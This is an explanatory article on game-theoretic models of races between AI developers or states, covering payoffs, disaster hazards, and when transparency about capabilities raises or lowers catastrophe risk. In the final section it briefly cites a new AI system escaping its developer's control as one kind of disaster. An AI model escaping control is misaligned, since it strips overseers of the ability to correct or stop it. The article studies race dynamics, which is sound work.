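# Transparency and trust in AI races: when rival developers can slow down together

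## Two developers and a shared disaster

An AI race is a contest between companies, or between states, to be the first to build the most capable AI systems. Economists and AI researchers study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Fast development may raise the chance of a disaster that ruins every competitor, but a developer that slows down alone can lose its market and still suffer a disaster its rival causes. Whether two rivals slow down together depends on the profits, the danger, and what each can see of the other and believes about it.

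Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, run two of the rival companies. On 20 January 2026 they spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and the forum published a transcript. Hassabis said that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would take some coordination. He expects AI to match human abilities in five to ten years. Amodei, who thinks it could happen in one or two, replied, "I prefer your timelines." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that when someone on another panel that week asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined it, he said, "I think so."

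Amodei also explained why he did not simply slow down. He said it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", meaning one with "geopolitical adversaries" building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he argued, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with the Davos remarks but place the enforcement problem between firms, a less trusting view of the companies than Amodei's, though they add that their players could also be states. Sources disagree about who said a further line from the session, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software, attributes it to Hassabis, while Transformer and Digital Watch's *The Day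 After AGI* (2026) attribute the sentiment to Amodei. The attribution matters little, since both men had already expressed the preference in other words.

### Two games that fit the same remarks

Game theory offers two quite different explanations for why two developers race when both would rather go slower. In each game below, the developers choose at the same time whether to slow down or race, and the numbers measure how good the result is for each developer.

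| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other slows down | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

The only difference is that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing alone than by slowing down together with its rival. In the coordination game, a lone racer still wins the market, but the risk of disaster is so high that sharing the market safely is worth more.

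If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, then in the prisoner's dilemma slowing down is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. Racing is worth 1 more whatever q is, so the developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down.

In the coordination game, slowing down is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Slowing down is at least as good when 4q ≥ 1 + 2q, which means q ≥ 1/2. A developer that is 60 per cent confident its rival will slow down therefore slows down too, but with the same payoffs it races if its confidence is only 40 per cent. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If slowing down alone brought −2 instead of 0, the developer would need to be at least 75 per cent confident.

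The Davos remarks are compatible with both games, because in both, each developer prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race and can sincerely call for one. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a developer would do once it was sure its rival had slowed down, and a statement on a conference stage is weak evidence about that. Transformer called the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for both kinds of incentive. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does; when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops. Since they assume the risk never falls as technology advances, a race can start as plain competition and later become a coordination problem.

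The remedies also differ, because assurances do nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other side slows down would reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, below the 3 each side gets when both slow down. The game would then become a coordination game with the same threshold of one half. So an enforceable agreement of the kind Amodei wanted can remove the temptation to cheat, but each side must still expect the other to comply.

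### RAND's study of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, worked out when a race between two countries takes one form or the other. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

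Each country in the model chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The countries choose once, simultaneously, and exactly one of them reaches AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of reaching AGI. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control over the AI or conflict between great powers.

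If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x, a gain worth (1/2 − x)(A − B), but also causes the loss c. If the gain exceeds c, the country does better to accelerate, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it does better to stay at the baseline too, and the game is a coordination game. If the rival accelerates, both countries will suffer c anyway. Accelerating then brings the same gain with no additional loss, so in this model it is always the better response to a rival that accelerates.

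Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, so the improvement is worth 1/4 × 8 = 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the disaster cost c is 1, and in a coordination game if it is 3. A country that holds back always gives up the 2, and it avoids c only if its rival also holds back, which happens with probability q. Holding back is therefore worthwhile when qc ≥ 2. If c is 3, q must be at least 2/3, and if c is 8, q need only be 1/4, so a country needs less trust in its rival when the disaster is worse. If c is 1, q would have to be 2, which is impossible, so holding back is never worthwhile and the countries are in the prisoner's dilemma.

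The study's title thus describes one of its two findings. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate A, B, x or c, so their model gives a condition but does not establish which game the United States and China are playing. The condition also depends on some strong assumptions, many of which they list. One is that both countries agree on the size of the prize and the danger. If one country put the damage at 1 and the other at 3, the first would race whatever the second did, and the second, knowing this, would race too, despite its greater fear. Another is that one racer does as much damage as two. If the second racer added more than 2 to the damage, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced at full speed.

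They also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until it does, each round brings interim returns from ordinary AI products. Both countries can then adopt a rule of staying at the baseline until the other accelerates, and accelerating forever afterwards. In an example using the numbers above, the cost is 1, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. The interim return is 1 when both hold back, 1.5 for a country that accelerates alone and 0.8 when both accelerate. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, keeping to the rule is worth 15 in total and breaking it about 13. If the chance is 90 per cent, keeping to it is worth about 6.1 and breaking it about 7.0. Restraint survives when both countries expect a long future of ordinary returns and collapses when they think AGI is close, which counts against the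 hope that rivals will become more careful near the end.

The rule works only if a country can tell that the other has accelerated. In discussing verification, Abraham and colleagues point out that a country cannot punish a breach it has not detected. However, their model treats detection as something the countries either have or lack, and does not account for delays in detection.

### Danger over time

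RAND's cost c applies all at once, when AGI arrives. Fudenberg and Koh spread the danger over the whole course of development by using a disaster hazard, λ, which is the rate at which an event that ends all developers' profits can occur, given that it has not occurred yet. With a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year, the probability of surviving ten years of racing is e^(−0.05 × 10), or about 61 per cent. Any constant hazard above zero makes disaster certain if the race never ends.

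In the paper's model, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and depends on the frontier, the technology level of whichever developer is further ahead. If both developers stop after ten years, the hazard ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If only one stops, both still face the hazard. The paper compares this to a threshold at an unknown height. Disaster strikes when the frontier crosses the threshold, which cannot happen while the frontier stays still.

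The discount rate, r, measures how quickly future profit loses value to a developer the longer it is delayed. At 10 per cent a year, a steady profit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.10 = 10 today. A hazard works like extra discounting, because a profit that may never arrive is worth less now. With a permanent hazard of 5 per cent a year, the same stream is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7. A developer would therefore want profits 50 per cent higher before it gave up safety and accepted that hazard. The calculation includes only the developer's own profits and no harm to anybody else, so when rivals run too much risk in these models, the risk is too high by their own selfish standard.

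### Promises, threats and the older patent races

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no developer gains by departing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race. The coordination game has one in which both slow down, because a developer that raced alone would drop from 4 to 3, and another in which both race, because a developer that slowed down alone would drop from 1 to 0. (It also has an unstable equilibrium in which both choose at random.) The definition doesn't favour the equilibrium in which both slow down, so two developers can be stuck racing even though neither is tempted to cheat on a slowdown.

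Much changes if one developer moves first in full view of the other. Suppose that in the coordination game the second developer threatens to race whatever the first one does. If the first developer believes the threat, it will race too, because racing gets it 1 and slowing down gets it 0, and these strategies form an equilibrium. But the threat isn't credible, because if the first developer slowed down, the second would get 4 for following and only 3 for racing. Subgame perfection rules out such cases by requiring that every threat or promise be worth carrying out when the time comes. The first developer then slows down, the second follows, and both receive 4. Neither has to trust the other's good will, but the first developer does need to know that its rival can work this out and will act on it. In the prisoner's dilemma the same sequence fails, because a second developer that had promised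 to follow would get 3 for keeping its word and 4 for breaking it.

Economists modelled rivals who react to each other long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, the first models of races for new technology, by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), gave each firm a single decision about how much to invest. Later models, by Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), let firms observe each other's progress and respond to it. These models could describe a firm moving early to shut out a rival, a follower leaping past the leader, or a firm that had fallen behind getting discouraged and slowing down.

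In those patent races, no disaster could hit both firms. A firm that fell behind and gave up lost the prize, but the winner's further research did not endanger it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader determines the risk of disaster, so a developer that drops out is still at risk while its rival continues. Its best hope of safety is that the rival sees it stop and stops too.

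## A one-shot race in which knowing the rival's strength can raise the risk

An older model of the AI race rules out that hope, because its developers choose once, at the same moment, and neither learns what the other chose until the race is over. They may, however, know beforehand how strong each of them is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that this knowledge often raises the chance of a disaster, a result they called surprising. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models build on it.

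Each developer has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The developer then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's level of safety affects the risk.

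A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the developer gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the developer does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can reflect commercial stakes as well as hostility. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and suggest that enmity may be low because the advantage of being first is small.

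The maximum µ measures how much talent and resources count compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score, which is enough to beat any fully careful rival if µ is 0.5. If µ is 10, it lets the weaker of two developers overtake a careful leader in only about a fifth of races.

### The leader's choice when both capabilities are public

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and its AI then works with probability almost s − Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at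 least e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader took full precautions, the laggard could overtake it with a safety just under 0.6, and winning that way would be worth almost 0.6 to the laggard, against 0.5 for losing. When the leader chooses 0.8, winning and losing are both worth 0.4 to the laggard, so it has no reason to cut its safety further. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays at 0.4, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. If neither developer has a lead, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

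The average risk depends on how likely each lead is. If µ is 2, a lead of Δ has a probability density of (2 − Δ)/2, so small leads are more common than large ones. At an enmity of 1, the leader takes full precautions whenever its lead is 1 or more, which happens in a quarter of races. For smaller leads, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ. The average risk is the integral of (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 from 0 to 1, which is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

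### Less knowledge, and often less danger

A developer that knows only its own capability must estimate its chance of winning from that alone. Cutting safety slightly wins it a few more races, but makes every race it would have won anyway more dangerous. Strong developers expect to win, so they have more to lose from reducing safety. With two developers, these effects balance at a safety level of c/(1 + e), where c is the developer's capability, and a developer whose capability is 1 + e or more takes full precautions.

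If neither developer knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety and each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra victory is worth se, the difference between winning and losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also lowers the developer's payoff by ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/2, which gives a safety of µ/(2e), capped at 1.

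The formulas for two developers give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 came close to it, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That describes a young field better than one in which companies already sell competing systems. For those companies, comparing the last two columns is more useful.

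When capability matters a lot, as in the row where µ is 10, public knowledge makes a disaster about seven times as likely. A developer that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak developer wins only if its rival is weak too. As µ grows, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/µ². Under public knowledge, the danger comes from the two developers being close in capability, whether both are weak or both are strong, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ. A strong developer that can't see its rival's capability assumes it is probably ahead and takes care, but it drops its precautions if it learns that the rival is just as strong.

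The last row shows the opposite. With an enmity of 0.5, a developer that knows only its own capability takes full precautions only if that capability is at least 1.5. When µ is 1, no developer reaches that level, so they all cut corners. If capabilities are public, a developer takes full precautions when it leads by at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. At this enmity, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when µ is below 5/3 and more dangerous when µ is above it. At an enmity of 1, it is never safer.

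Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging developers to share what they know about their capabilities when enmity and µ are low, and to keep it private otherwise. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This is a serious drawback, because they also hoped that trust would lower enmity and make agreements possible.

Enmity can also fall without any change in how developers feel about each other. Bova and colleagues add a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI, which leaves the winner with less to keep. If the winner gives away half, and the developers value the donations as highly as their own profits, the pledge effectively halves enmity. For two developers with public capabilities and a µ of 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent. If the developers see no value in the donations,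 the pledge has no effect. Bova and colleagues also find that developers would rarely want to withdraw from the pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

### When the stronger side can lose

In all these cases the developer with the higher score is certain to win, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a race between equals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

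The difference is clearest for two states that know they are equally capable, the case in which Armstrong and colleagues' leader takes no precautions. Now a state that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by only mε/4. Each extra victory is still worth se, and the cut still lowers the state's payoff by ε in half of all races. The gain and loss balance when safety is 2/(me), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both states take full precautions when m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.11 when m is 20.

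So luck removes much of the danger of a close and public race. It reduces the danger less when states know only their own capability, because the gap between winner and loser is typically wider and a little luck hardly changes who wins. These states therefore become careful more slowly as m falls. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private knowledge is safer when m is above 6 and public knowledge is safer when m is below 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

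In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut their precautions if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps in early research or a new field, where progress is hard to predict, but does harm near the end of a race or in a well-established field. The older finding is still repeated without this qualification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether states might agree to stop developing superintelligence, says simply that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely.

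Applying the rule to a real race requires knowing how decisive the race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to measure. They look instead at how confident the participants were. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build one first. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities would become more dangerous as the goal got closer.

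Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples of openness and secrecy are less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this and believed it was far behind, so it began a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning it was ahead, so its mistake explains the start of the build-up better than its size.

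They contrast this with the space race, in which the Soviet Union openly launched its first satellite and the United States, close behind, launched its own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a similar response. These cases show rivals hurrying or holding back, but they offer little evidence about how many precautions anyone dropped, which is the model's subject.

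Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Suppose each side's precautions count for half of overall safety, perhaps because both run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. If enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the level of safety they choose falls by 45 per cent, unless it was already at the maximum.

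### More competitors and bigger prizes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and public capabilities, going from two developers to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. The exception is a race in which capability matters a lot and each developer knows only its own. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two developers to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak developers cut corners and a weak one seldom beats four others.

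Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the one-shot race as a market. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI ends in catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic, even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

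In a crowded enough market, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI brings its builder 10 and its rivals nothing if all goes well, that a catastrophe costs everyone 30, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Winning is then worth −10 on average and losing −15. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each wants to be the one. Firms can't end up racing towards an expected loss in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the worst payoff is 0 and the race always ends with somebody building the AI.

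Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical market size. When there are few enough firms that AGI is still worth having, extra resources make it safer, because firms spend part of the money on safety. Beyond the critical size, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market of two or three companies. Dziuda proposes limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such policies can help in some environments, and a regulator cannot tell from the model whether the present industry has passed the critical size.

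In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize for being first and how much from firms ignoring the risk they impose on each other. His estimate covers three AI labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and it compares their race with a single rule set in their joint interest. If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing. If the chance is 25 per cent, it accounts for 44 per cent. These shares average two ways of doing the calculation and depend on assumed figures for the danger and the speed of the race, so they are stronger evidence that the prize matters than of its exact share.

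Gan also considers labs that share their capabilities instead of only revealing how strong they are. If every lab published its findings about capability at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace the joint rule would set. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that a rival is level with you makes you hurry only because a little more risk can still put you in front. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, labs hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read them too.

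### Choosing only once

The Harris School account adds that if one firm could convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too. But Gan finds that when one lab holds back alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Either response requires rivals to learn of the restraint before they choose their own pace, which is impossible in a race where everyone chooses at the same time.

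Suppose two equally strong developers with an enmity of 0.5 both took full precautions. Each would win half the time and receive 0.75 on average. But if either cut its safety very slightly, it would be sure to win and receive almost 1, so in equilibrium both take no precautions and receive 0. Publishing their capabilities doesn't help, because each already knows the other is its equal. Neither can see whether the other is being careful. Fudenberg and Koh point out that developers in a static race don't observe and react to each other.

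## A race in which each developer sees at once that the other has stopped

In the base model of *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, each developer sees at once when its rival stops and can respond immediately. Two identical developers start together, and each advances at the same fixed speed until it decides to stop. A developer's technology level is the time it has spent racing, so one that stops after three years stays at level 3. It keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less if its rival moves ahead. The disaster hazard, λ, depends on the frontier technology level and falls to zero once both have stopped.

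Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent. In an August 2026 revision, they defend this by arguing that a developer would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure to resume, which may cost too much to be practical. They also assume that both developers know how the hazard depends on the frontier, and that it never falls as the frontier advances. Another step forward must raise a developer's profit by at least as large a percentage against a strong rival as against a weak one. Finally, once a developer is level or ahead, the percentage gain in profit from each further step must fall relative to the hazard.

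One of their examples, a "score contest", makes the model concrete. Each developer competes for a prize that grows with its own technology, and wins a share of it that depends on how the two technologies compare. A developer at level x whose rival is at level y earns

π(x, y) = e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)) a year.

The first factor is the prize, which grows at the rate β, set here to 0.3. The second is the developer's share of the prize, which depends on γ, a measure of how strongly customers favour the better product. With γ = 1, two level developers get half each, and a developer one year ahead gets 73 per cent. The hazard is 0.2e^(0.4t) when the frontier is at t, so it starts at 20 per cent a year and doubles about every 21 months. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

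### Why no race passes the ceiling

Suppose a developer is level with its rival and expects the rival to stay where it is. If the developer continues, it gains 30 per cent a year from the growing prize and 50 per cent a year from its growing share, so its profit rises at the rate β + γ/2 = 0.8. It also risks losing all its future profits at the rate λ. Gain and loss are percentages of the same stream of profits, so neither the size of the stream nor the discount rate affects the comparison. The developer should continue while λ is below 0.8 and stop when λ reaches 0.8. That happens when 0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, or t = 2.5 × ln 4, which is about 3.47.

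The expectation is wrong while the rival is still racing, because neither developer gains share if both advance together. Fudenberg and Koh imagine a "representative firm" that makes this mistake at every moment, treating its rival as if it had just stopped. The firm overestimates what it can gain by continuing, so it stops only when even the overestimated gain no longer justifies the risk. The level at which it stops is the ceiling, τ^R, which is 3.47 in the example.

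Real developers know that their rivals are moving, so at the ceiling they have even less reason to continue. Working backwards from the end of the race, we can prove that the fear of being the only one to stop doesn't make them continue.

The first case is a developer whose rival has already stopped, at or below the ceiling. The representative firm's calculation assumes that the rival will not advance, so it is now correct. If the rival stopped at the ceiling, the developer does best to stop there too. If the rival stopped earlier, it is weaker, and another step brings the developer no larger a percentage gain than it would against a rival at the ceiling. The developer therefore has no reason to pass the ceiling in either case.

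Suppose both developers are still racing when they reach the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees it, becomes a lone survivor and stops as well. The danger ends and each keeps half the market. In the example, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, each developer's future profits are worth 14.1.

Continuing for another six months would carry about a 36 per cent chance of disaster. Doing so and then stopping would be worth 13.2 on average to the developer if its rival stayed where it was, but only 10.6 if the rival kept pace and then stopped too. Continuing is never worth more than it would be against a rival that does not move, because one that does takes customers and may prolong the danger. Stopping at the ceiling is therefore better whatever the rival had planned.

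The same reasoning solved the coordination game when one developer moved first in full view of the other. Here too, a threat to keep racing whatever the other does isn't credible, and the developers can't be stuck in a race beyond the ceiling, because either can end it by stopping. This works only if the rival sees the stop at once. If the rival found out late, it would keep racing in the meantime and leave the developer that stopped exposed.

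### The floor

The lower limit is the level at which a developer would stop if its rival had never left level 0. Fudenberg and Koh call this developer a monopolist, although its rival keeps a few customers in the score contest. The developer's profit grows at the rate 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), which starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.3 as it runs out of customers to win over. This rate equals the hazard at a level of about 1.91, when the rival still has 13 per cent of the market.

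No equilibrium leaves the frontier below the floor. If one developer stops, it does so at level 0 or higher, so the survivor gains at least as much from each step as the monopolist would and goes at least as far. The frontier could end up below the floor only if both developers stopped there at the same instant. But then either could do better by waiting a moment, seeing the other stop and continuing alone.

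### Stopping together or apart

The temptation to let the other stop first also rules out a joint stop anywhere between the floor and the ceiling. It even rules out the stop that the two developers would choose if they could commit to it. When they advance together, their shares don't change, so each gains only the 30 per cent a year from the growing prize. They would therefore do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.3, at a level of about 1.01, which is well below the floor.

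| What happens in the example | Value to each developer at the start of the race |
|---|---|
| Neither ever races | 5.0 |
| Both stop at 1.01 | 5.3 |
| One stops at 1.01 and the other races on to 2.34 | 1.9 for the first to stop, 7.1 for the other |
| Both stop at the ceiling, 3.47 | 3.6 |

A promise to stop at 1.01 would fail because a developer that broke it would get 7.1 instead of 5.3. The developer that kept its word could not respond, because its own stop is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if developers could restart, the threat of restarting could support such an early stop.

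In the model, a race with permanent stops can end in only two ways. Either both developers stop together at the ceiling, or one stops first and the other stops later, still below the ceiling. In the second case, the first to stop gives up customers to end the danger sooner. The lower the level at which it stops, the sooner its rival has no reason to move further ahead.

In the example this is a poor trade. Stopping first is worth 1.9 to a developer at level 1 and 3.4 at level 3, while waiting until the ceiling is worth 3.6. The August revision proves that if waiting until the ceiling beats stopping first at every earlier level, every equilibrium ends with both developers at the ceiling. A developer would stop early in such a game only if it feared that its rival would otherwise stop first at a later point, leaving it no better off. But the rival would do still worse by stopping first at that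 point, so it too must fear a later and even less attractive stop. Each stop in this chain is worth less than the one before, yet the levels keep rising towards a ceiling worth more than any of the stops. The chain can't continue, so neither developer stops early.

In the example, every equilibrium ends at 3.47, by which time the chance of a disaster is 78 per cent. If the two developers stopped together at 1.01, it would be 22 per cent. Even by their own selfish standard, they would do better never to race than to race under perfect transparency. Seeing each other stop prevents an endless race, in which disaster would be certain, but it doesn't lead to the short race they would both prefer.

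### What moves the two limits

The race goes so far mainly because the developers are competing for market share. The next table shows the same example with different values of γ. Each chance of disaster is for a race whose frontier stops at the limit shown.

| Strength of rivalry, γ | Floor | Ceiling | Disaster by the floor | Disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
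| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 45% | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |

When γ is 0, each developer gets half the market no matter what it does, and the floor and ceiling both equal the stopping point the two would choose together. As γ rises, a small lead wins more customers, so the ceiling keeps rising. The floor rises at first, then falls because a developer far ahead of its rival soon has nearly the whole market and little left to win.

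Strong rivalry also makes stopping first more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equilibrium in which one developer is always assigned to stop first and chooses its best moment. In the example, the two stop together when γ is below about 1.8 and separately when it is higher. When γ is 2, the first stops at about 3.9 and the second at about 4.2, compared with a ceiling of 4.68.

A higher hazard lowers both limits. If the hazard in the original example starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the floor falls from 1.91 to 0.94 and the ceiling from 3.47 to 1.73. The chance of disaster by the ceiling also falls, from 78 to 63 per cent. The technology is twice as dangerous at every level, but the developers stop so much earlier that they run less risk overall. This holds only if both developers know the true hazard. If they believed it started at 0.2, they would race to 3.47 and face a 95 per cent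 chance of disaster.

The outcome also depends on how the hazard grows. If it stayed at 0.2, the gain of 0.8 would always be larger and there would be no ceiling, while at a constant 0.8 or more both developers would stop immediately.

Multiplying the whole prize by ten, however, would change neither limit. In this model, a developer loses its own future profits in a disaster, so a bigger prize increases the gain from racing and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion. In RAND's model of two countries, the loss from a disaster is a fixed sum, so a bigger prize strengthens the temptation to race.

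Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows that competition doesn't always push the ceiling far above the floor. Two manufacturers decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Better technology lowers their costs. When the highest price any buyer would pay is 5, the initial cost is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.5, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59. The chance of disaster is about 23 per cent by the time technology reaches the floor and 25 per cent by the time it reaches the ceiling. The gap is small because costs can't fall below zero, so progress soon brings little extra profit.

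In that example, a more valuable market even encourages restraint. If buyers would pay up to 9, both manufacturers would stop immediately, because they already earn comfortable profits and cutting costs further would raise those profits by only a small percentage. So it matters a lot whether AI resembles this market or the score contest. A company whose customers quickly switch to whichever model is slightly better faces something closer to the score contest with a high γ.

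In both examples, the developers start level and stay level until one stops, so the model doesn't cover a race in which one company is already a year ahead.

### If the danger outlasts the race

All these results assume that the danger ends when development stops. That assumption fits a disaster that happens during development, such as a new system escaping its developer's control, but it fits other dangers less well. In the August revision, Fudenberg and Koh give the example of AI that enables somebody to build a deadly pathogen. But such a system could remain dangerous for as long as people could use it, even if nobody built a more advanced one.

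In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at the level reached by the frontier after everyone has stopped. A developer that stops at level t then values its profits at π/(r + λ) instead of π/r, where r is the discount rate. It bears the existing hazard whether or not it goes on, so the cost of going on is only the increase in the hazard. The representative firm now stops when

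D log π(t, t) ≤ λ′(t) / (r + λ(t)).

The left side is the percentage gain in profit from advancing past a rival that has stopped. This gain is 0.8 in the score contest. On the right, λ′ is how fast the hazard rises as the frontier advances, and the ratio is the percentage of a developer's remaining value that the extra hazard destroys.

In the worked example the hazard grows at 40 per cent a year, so λ′ is 0.4λ. With r at 0.1, the ratio is 0.4λ/(0.1 + λ), which rises from 0.27 at the start to 0.36 when the hazard reaches 0.8, and always stays below 0.4. The gain of 0.8 is always larger, so the condition is never met and the ceiling disappears. This doesn't prove that both developers race forever. A developer whose rival was stuck at level 0 would still stop at about 3.0, because its gain eventually falls towards 0.3. But two developers at the same level no longer reach a point where each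 can be sure that the race would end if it stopped.

In this version, developers decide whether to stop based on how fast the risk grows. Even a severe hazard gives them no reason to stop once it is no longer rising, because stopping would not reduce it. Fudenberg and Koh add that raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes the race longer. They call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since a developer that is already likely to lose everything has little to lose if the risk rises further.

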